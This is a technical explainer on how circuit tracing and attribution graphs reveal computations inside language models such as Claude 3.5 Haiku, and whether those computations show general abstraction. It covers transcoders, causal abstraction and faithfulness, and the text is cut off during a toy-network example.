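# What circuit studies reveal inside large language models, and whether they show abstraction

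## What would count as abstraction inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps the finished model uses to get from a question to an answer. Training encodes those steps in billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Since March 2025, researchers have traced parts of the computation behind individual answers in a commercial model, and the best-known of these studies concluded that the model works with general abstractions. To judge that conclusion, we need some vocabulary and a decision about what should count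 as abstraction.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector a transformer keeps at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Large models have many layers, such as the 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3.

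In each layer, attention heads first move information from earlier token positions to the current one. In "the opposite of small is", for example, they can move information about "small" to the last position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately, using simple units called neurons, which each compute one number from their input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

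The residual stream is a crowded, shared channel that does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The obvious way to interpret a network is neuron by neuron, and this worked surprisingly well in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and connections that build a car detector from wheel and window detectors. They called the meaningful units features and linked sets of features circuits. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic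 neurons like this one quickly make circuits hard to interpret, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 connections between meanings.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, the network stored more than two, at angles where they interfered slightly with one another. This interference does little harm because rare features seldom occur together. These results come from small networks trained on synthetic data, and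 the researchers call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." For full-sized language models, superposition remains a hypothesis that researchers were still disputing in 2026.

"Feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues offer three candidates in one paper without committing to any. From here on, it means a unit extracted from a model's activity that is active on few inputs and often matches a nameable concept. This defines a feature by what an extraction tool produces, which leaves open whether the model itself computes in those units. A circuit is a set of features or components together with the causal links by which they produce a behaviour.

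This line of research took five years to get from vision models to Claude. It first moved to toy transformers with one or two layers and no MLP layers, because MLP layers had proved hard to analyze. It then turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large set. If the model stores features in superposition, this separates them. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used such features to build "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration in which strengthening one feature made the model keep returning to the subject of the bridge. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes the two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025 as the follow-up. One of them, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), presents a method for linking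 features into graphs of a computation, using transcoders instead of autoencoders. The other applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

### The claim

The second paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), says in its discussion section that the model "employs remarkably general abstractions that span multiple domains." Three findings support this claim. First, the model uses some of the same mechanisms for several human languages. Second, features used in ordinary sums are also used in very different texts that require addition, and the paper calls this reuse "a generalizable abstraction that appears to have emerged with model scale." Third, during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model seems to have formed a general concept of "harmful request"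 from many narrower ones. The paper presents its case studies as existence proofs for particular prompts, so the claim is broader than any single case.

"Emerged" can mean two things here. It can mean that nobody designed the mechanism. Every circuit in a language model is emergent in this sense, even the clumsy ones, because a fairly simple training algorithm produced them all. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to evolution. "Emerged" can also mean that the mechanism appears only once a model is large enough or has trained for long enough. Showing this requires comparing models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training. The sentence about addition is a claim about size, but the paper's chapter on addition examines only Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the comparison with a smaller model is in the chapter on languages. "Harmful request" is a case of emergence through training,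 with no claim about size.

### Concept, procedure, description

"Abstraction" is the harder word, because it covers three different things in this literature.

An abstract concept is an internal state that represents something general, such as largeness, whatever word the text used for it. An abstract procedure is a way of operating on such states, such as "give the opposite" or "add these two". A model might have abstract concepts without abstract procedures. For example, it might have a single representation of "large" for all languages but have memorised the opposite of every adjective separately.

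A researcher's description of a network is abstract when it leaves out detail. A diagram with boxes marked "small", "opposite" and "large" omits nearly everything the network did, but it may still be correct. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) treats Anthropic's work as abstraction in this sense, an attempt to replace a complex network with an interpretable surrogate, and lists what the surrogate leaves out, including how attention works. It is easy to mistake a general description of a model for evidence that the model has a general concept. A correct diagram of how a model answered one question about Dallas simplifies that one computation, but doesn't show whether the "Texas" part has any use elsewhere.

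When is such a description correct? The theory of causal abstraction gives the most exact answer available. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about networks. Take the network as a detailed causal model L and the proposed algorithm as a simpler causal model H. An alignment assigns to each variable of H its own group of variables in L, and lets some variables of L drop out. It also supplies two translations: τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

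τ(the state of L after i) = the state of H after ω(i).

Changing something inside the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

In their worked example, a network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it on triangle–triangle and square–square, where the answer is "true". They then run it again, but overwrite the part that supposedly holds the result for the first pair with activity from a run whose first pair was triangle–square. If the algorithm describes the network, the answer should change to "false". This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm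 agree gives a graded score. Such a score is needed in practice because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, work on large models aims at approximate causal abstraction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The match would then reflect the translation rather than the network. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which means assuming that models store information linearly. Even a perfect score is therefore good evidence for a description only if the translation is simple, and it doesn't show whether the algorithm described is general.

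### Five tests

No published source gives an agreed checklist for that further question, so the five tests below are working criteria drawn from several literatures. All of them look inside the model, because a model that handles "large", "grand" and "大" correctly may have one concept or three, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone. The running example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

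*Invariance across surface forms* means that the same internal state appears when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A unit that responds to "large" but not to "grand" is a word detector. Training a simple classifier to read "large" off the model's activity in all three languages is too easy a test. With enough neurons, a classifier can separate almost any grouping of conditions, even if each condition produces a random pattern of activity, as Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) explain in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Their stricter measure trains the classifier on some conditions and tests it on others. They recorded from monkeys whose task switched between two unmarked contexts, and tested whether a classifier trained to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials could also do so on unrewarded ones. The equivalent test here would be to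 train on English and French and test on Chinese. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern for rules, whose representations in the middle layers depend less on vocabulary.

*Causal role* means that later steps in the model use the state. A classifier can find information in a model's activity even if no later step uses it, so researchers need to change the state and check whether the output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt it was answering. The features for largeness should pass the same kind of test.

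*Reuse across tasks* means that the model uses the same features for different tasks, as well as for different wordings of one task. The features for "large" that help it find an opposite should also help it compare the sizes of two cities or describe a coat that does not fit. If each task has its own features for "large", the model has a collection of special cases, even if each set of features also works in French.

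*Recombination with new contents* requires that the parts of a computation can be separated and recombined. In the running example, the parts are an operation (opposite), an operand (small) and an output language, and we should be able to replace any one of them without changing the other two. A model that had stored whole answers would have no separate parts to replace.

The most direct published version of this test concerns computer code. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked whether coding models represent what a program computes separately from the language it is written in. After a model had processed the task description, they blocked its access to that text, so that it had to write the program from its internal state, and then they edited that state. In "transport" they changed one function into another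 using an edit estimated only from other programming languages. In "installation" they supplied a function that the prompt had left open. In "composition" the prompt named neither function nor language, and they added one edit for the function, estimated from other languages, and one for the language, estimated from other functions. They counted an edit as successful if the resulting program passed its unit tests. Composing function and language worked well in the models they had selected, but adding a third factor, whether the program uses recursion or iteration, was substantially harder. The study used only four programming tasks, and the prompts used to build the edits had exactly the same wording as the prompts that received them, which probably raised the success rate, according to the paper.

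*Extension to unfamiliar cases* is the most demanding test and the hardest to run, because training data for language models are so broad that a model can seem to generalise when it has merely seen similar cases. For example, a text might introduce an invented word, "brellic", and explain that it means very big. If the features for "large" become active at "brellic" and the model then gives "small" as its opposite, memorised pairs are a poor explanation. The cases must be unfamiliar to the model itself. The classifier method of Bernardi and colleagues does not meet this requirement, because the held-out conditions were new to the classifier but the monkeys had met them many times. Christensen and colleagues came closer by fine-tuning models on invented algorithms written only in Python, and found that the learning carried over to other programming languages.

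Passing any of these tests is stronger evidence than failing it. Christensen and colleagues also trained two small transformers on the same artificial data until they predicted it equally well. One passed the composition test in 99% of trials and the other in 9%. But the second model had little task information at the position the researchers edited, so its failure may show only that they edited the wrong position.

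## How does an attribution graph trace a model's computation?

An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features instead of neurons, which takes a lot of compute but is needed only once per model. For each prompt, they correct this imitation so that it reproduces the model's activity exactly, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. They discard the weakest contributions and group similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the activity of features in that model.

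### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing a computation. A feature usually involves many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input, so following a feature through even one MLP layer is rarely practical. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this because they describe a model's activity at one point rather than the step from one point to the next.

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained one for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers all the MLP layers together. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all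 later layers.

To find out which features are active, the CLT takes the residual stream x at layer ℓ, for one token position, and computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ).

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the direction that one feature detects. Multiplying W_enc by the residual stream vector gives one number per feature, which measures how far the vector points in that feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps the number if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise replaces it with zero.

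The CLT then imitates the output of each MLP layer:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ (over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ · a_ℓ′.

The imitated output at layer ℓ is the sum of what active features from that layer and earlier ones write there. Each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, so its contribution can differ from layer to layer. In a 17-layer CLT, for example, a feature at layer 3 has fifteen output vectors.

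Training minimises the sum of two terms:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the imitated output ŷ and the real output y, summed over layers. The sparsity term penalizes each active feature i based on its activation multiplied by the size of everything it writes. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one, so the penalty works roughly like a count of active features. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

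Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the largest Haiku CLT on about 16 billion tokens of text. On average, 235 of its features were active per token, or fewer than one in 100,000.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. In many models, later layers write to the residual stream at ever larger magnitudes, so early information fades unless the model keeps amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders therefore learn near-copies of the same feature at successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but if the original model does work through a chain of steps,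 the graph hides it.

### From a general stand-in to an exact copy of one run

The replacement model uses the imitated MLP outputs in place of the real ones and keeps everything else the same. It runs on any prompt, but errors at one layer distort the input to the next. The best version for the 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

This is too inaccurate for tracing a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which are the weights each attention head gives to earlier token positions. They also record the denominators used in normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer, and the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs at every layer and position. The local replacement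 model uses the recorded attention patterns and denominators, and adds the differences back in as constants.

On that prompt, the local replacement model matches every activation and every output score of the original model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss. Even a very poor transcoder would give an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away.

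### Why freezing makes the edges linear

Contributions are easy to measure in a linear system because they add up, and doubling a source doubles its contribution. A transformer is nonlinear in its MLP neurons, its attention patterns and its normalisation. A head's attention weights depend on the residual stream, so a change in the stream alters both the information the head moves and the weight it gives that information. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so any one contribution shrinks when the others grow.

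In the local replacement model, features replace the neurons, and the attention weights and normalization denominators are fixed numbers. If an attention head gives the word "small" a weight of 0.7, it multiplies whatever a feature wrote at "small" by 0.7 and by a fixed matrix, then adds the result at its destination, regardless of what else is in the stream. The path from one feature's output to a later feature's input therefore involves only addition and multiplication by constants, and the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature.

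### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens (the vectors they start from), the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w_s→t,

the activation of the source times a "virtual weight". The virtual weight measures how strongly the target would respond to one unit of the source's activity:

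w_s→t = Σ (over layers ℓ from the source's up to the one before the target's) d_s,ℓᵀ · J_ℓ · e_t.

Here d_s,ℓ is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target detects. The matrix J_ℓ combines all the frozen routes between them, through the residual stream and through attention heads. The formula measures how much of what the source writes arrives, over all these routes, in the direction the target detects.

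Because everything along the way is linear, the input to a feature, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s edge(s→t).

The graph accounts for all of a feature's activity, although part of it may come from error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe an open implementation in *circuit-tracer*, point out that a single backward pass through the model from a target gives all the edges into it. Earlier methods that switched off features one by one needed a separate run for each feature.

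### An invented example

An example graph for the prompt "the opposite of small is" has four nodes: the token "small", a feature for smallness, a feature that promotes the word "large" (a "say large" feature), and the output "large". The numbers below are invented. A token has no activation of its own, so it counts as 1.

| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
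|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" → smallness | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| "small" → say "large" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| smallness → say "large" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| smallness → output | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| say "large" → output | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The smallness feature receives an input of 4. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 4. The "say large" feature receives 2 + 2 = 4, and the output receives 1 + 4 = 5.

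How important is smallness for the answer? Its direct edge supplies only a fifth of the output's input, but it also acts through "say large". To count every path, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and divide them by the target's total, which gives the shares in the last column. They arrange these shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one step, A² the paths of two steps, A³ the paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is therefore

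B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side gives the whole infinite sum in a single calculation.

In the example, smallness has a total influence of 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 on the output, three times its direct influence. "Say large" has an influence of 0.8. The token "small" has an influence of 0.4 through "say large" alone and 0.6 through smallness. These add up to 1.0 because the token is the graph's only source of information.

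Influence is based on absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer scores as high as one that strongly promotes it.

### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs are far larger than this, with millions of edges possible even for a short prompt. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output tokens, weighted by each token's probability, and keeps the top-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of that influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total score. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

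These thresholds are a compromise chosen by hand, and they affect what a reader sees. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for another acronym prompt had 236 nodes with a node threshold of 95%, 55 with the default of 80% and 27 with 70%.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers label each feature after reading the texts that activate it most and looking at the words it promotes. They then group features that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes. The features in a supernode should promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction, but there is no fixed rule. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

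This manual step takes a lot of work and leaves room for judgement. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do it and reports useful results. The procedure is still simple and ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features, all of which human researchers use.

### Testing the graph on the original model

An edge describes the local replacement model, so researchers need interventions to find out whether the original model behaves the same way. In the invented graph, switching off smallness should cut the input to "say large" from 4 to 2 and the input to the output from 5 to 2. The second figure depends on the threshold of "say large". If the threshold were 3 instead of 1, an input of 2 would leave the feature inactive, and the output would receive nothing. The edges add up exactly for the activity that occurred, but they are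 less reliable for predicting the effect of a change.

The original model has no CLT features. To change one, researchers alter the outputs of the MLP layers by the amount that the feature would have contributed. Adding this amount at every layer as the model runs could count the effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already affect what layer 3 produces. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate all the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed. After the last layer in the range, the model computes its MLP outputs freely again. The attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

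This design limits what a successful test can show. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the same fixed weights that defined the edge now carry the change. The effect on C and the output is the informative result. To get a visible effect, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activity instead of zero. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

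### The acronym "DAG"

In the paper's main worked example, the 18-layer research model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. For example, "Digital" leads to "say D_" and "Analytics" to "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, and then into the output. Other features respond to being inside an acronym, or to an N at the start of one, and they matter because the N is already there and the model has to continue from it.

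Supernodes are convenient when several features play the same role in a prompt. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to it in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

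The researchers then suppressed each supernode in turn by setting it to the opposite of its original activity. Suppressing a word's supernode weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph, where that node combines the two letters. Suppressing "say _A" had little effect on the answer until they made the intervention five times as strong. That supernode contains one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it affects the answer indirectly, through "say DA_".

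By the five tests, this is good evidence of a causal role. The separate paths also suggest that the model assembles the acronym from parts. But the graph covers only one title. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, five research organisations describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

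Researchers have to compare graphs across prompts to test for invariance or reuse. Grouping features into supernodes makes this harder, because different members of the same supernode may be active on different prompts.

In principle, a more general map could show the connections between all features at once, because the part of a virtual weight that runs directly through the residual stream, without attention, is the same on every prompt. Interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share the same stream, so nearly all pairs have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Even among the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model, a significant proportion linked features that never occurred together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

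Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features it connects are active together. This makes many more connections interpretable, but it also changes which ones look important and can miss cases where one feature reliably keeps another from activating.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head took it from that position. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that its main role is to direct attention, an effect their method cannot detect. In other cases, the graph omits the step that most needs explaining. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active on the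 text after "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. There can be up to 30 million features, so researchers can study a graph only because it includes just the few that are active. But a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, these features are off, so the graph omits them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when researchers already have a suspicion to follow up, but the graph doesn't show them which inactive features to look for.

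### How the method spread

Dunefsky and colleagues developed the core of the calculation before the graphs of Claude were made. For two features at the same token position, they split each connection into the source's activation, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed product of the source's output vector and the target's input vector. They could interpret a feature from the fixed part alone, without looking at any text that activates it. In GPT-2 small, they found a feature whose strongest input tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects mainly Polish surnames. Without knowing which type each feature was, they also judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

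Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the 2025 method two months after the original papers. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the circuit-tracer library. Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make a graph, label it and run interventions without writing code. By the time of the joint report, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there. The report's contributors reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, but with pieces missing, and error nodes blocked the most important paths in many graphs.

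CLTs remained hard to train, and most open work used per-layer transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for the whole process. They trained a CLT with about a million features for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The recorded activity for this run would have filled about 20 terabytes, so they compressed it to around four.

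*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training penalty on active features with a fixed number of active features per token across the whole model. Training determines how that number is divided among the layers. On Qwen3-8B, with a budget of 360 features for 36 layers, the hardest middle layer received about 14 and the last layer fewer than one. Only 3% of the features permanently stopped activating, compared with 41% under the older recipe, and the reconstruction was more accurate.

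In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced that Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs with nodes for attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to image generation by applying transcoders to a model that generates images.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter model that accepts pictures and text, completes "This is the planet" when shown a picture of Mars. When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the output changed to Earth. This is weaker evidence than the tests on Ameisen's model because they intervened on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The result shows that this version works as the graph describes, but the original model might work differently.

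Model size still limits circuit research. The package page for *circuit-tracer* lists transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion parameters, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes open circuit research on models above 8 billion as rare. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model behind the best-known claims, so outside researchers can look for similar circuits in other models but cannot rerun the original tracing.

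## Do the graphs describe the model or only its stand-in?

An attribution graph exactly describes the local replacement model. It is evidence about the original model only if the two compute in roughly the same way, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. A replacement model can give the right answers without having this property. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps.

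### How closely the stand-in matches

Ameisen and colleagues measured the match in several ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | The most likely next token in the replacement model and in the original | About 50% of selected prompts (18-layer model) |
| Reconstruction error | Imitated and real MLP outputs | About 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
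| Completeness score | Input from features and tokens with input from error nodes, averaged over important nodes | 0.80 (CLT), 0.78 (per-layer), on an example prompt |
| Replacement score | Influence on the output that starts at tokens with influence that starts at error nodes | 0.61 (CLT), 0.37 (per-layer), on the same prompt |
| Influence and ablation | A feature's influence on later features in the graph and the effect of switching it off in the original | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
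| Response to a perturbation | The direction of the resulting change in the local replacement model and in the original | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later |

The 50% figure depends on the choice of prompts. The researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used its own prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

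Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs, scaled by the size of the real ones. It is nearly twice as high for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for the research model, and the claims about abstraction are based on Haiku.

The completeness and replacement scores both measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Suppose a path runs from a token through two features to the output, and each node after the token gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the tokens. Longer paths therefore have lower replacement scores even if the share of error is the same at each step. This could explain most of the CLT's advantage in replacement score on the example prompt, where its completeness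 score is almost the same as that of the per-layer transcoders. The researchers report average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. But shorter paths are an improvement only if they match the original model's computation.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. In the joint report by five research organisations, Lindsey and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 transcoders brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

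The perturbation test is the most direct measure of faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original, then compared how it spread. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.8 after one layer, which is reasonably good, but the errors compounded over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. Larger CLTs reconstructed the model's activity more accurately but did no better on this test, and in some respects did worse.

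### Which interventions are real tests

Claims about particular mechanisms rest on interventions in the original model, but some of these interventions are almost certain to agree with the graph. Suppose researchers use constrained patching to change a feature at layer 1 and hold layers fixed up to layer 5, called the intervention layer. A feature at layer 3 will then respond exactly as its direct edge in the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues describe this kind of validation as trivial.

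After layer 5, the prediction can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the predicted effect, or an indirect path in the graph may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence. The correlation of 0.72 also calls for caution. For each feature they switched off, Ameisen and colleagues held the MLP outputs fixed until two layers later, so some nearby feature pairs probably agreed automatically. The correlation also ignores whether an effect was positive or negative.

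Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. Trying several makes sense because suppression can fail at some layers. In the acronym example, "Analytics" works through features such as "say _A", which start at layer 13. If the intervention extends past those features, their outputs are already fixed and suppressing "Analytics" cannot change them. But the largest of several effects is likely to overstate how much the mechanism normally contributes.

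The interventions are also unnaturally strong. The researchers set suppressed features to negative values and often made injected features much more active than normal. Changes that large could alter an answer through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

For these reasons, what the new answer is matters more than whether the answer changes. Damage to many parts of a model could make "large" less likely after "the opposite of small is", but it would be very unlikely to produce the opposite of "hot". Lindsey and colleagues got that result when they replaced the model's representation of smallness with one of heat. They also chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results, though they could still adjust the layer and strength of the intervention.

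Most of these tests change a whole supernode at once, so they don't show which of its features matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two "green" features that respond to similar texts and promote similar words. Both are active when a user asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red". Suppressing the second has no effect on that answer, but it makes the model give the hex value for blue when the user asks for the hex value of green. In ten groups of similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify the one that would change the answer. With only example texts, it ranked the right feature little better than chance. It did somewhat better when it also had information on which later features each candidate connects to.

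Even a specific effect on the output does not confirm the whole graph. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used small open models to repeat Anthropic's test of whether a model plans its rhymes. The study reproduced the shape of the original intervention curve but found no features for planned words at the line break, where the original had located them. The small models may work differently from Claude. Some settings also had to be guessed because, according to the study, the original reports no steering strengths or baseline probabilities.

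### How a stand-in can learn the wrong mechanism

CLT features can write to every later layer, which makes shortcuts possible. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also contains Denmark features, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the same reinforcement happens in the original model.

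Nobody knows the true mechanism in that case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* avoids this difficulty with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and should answer "true" only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
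g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. All the others are 0. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first layer produces e = 1 and g = 1, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The network first compares each pair and then combines the results.

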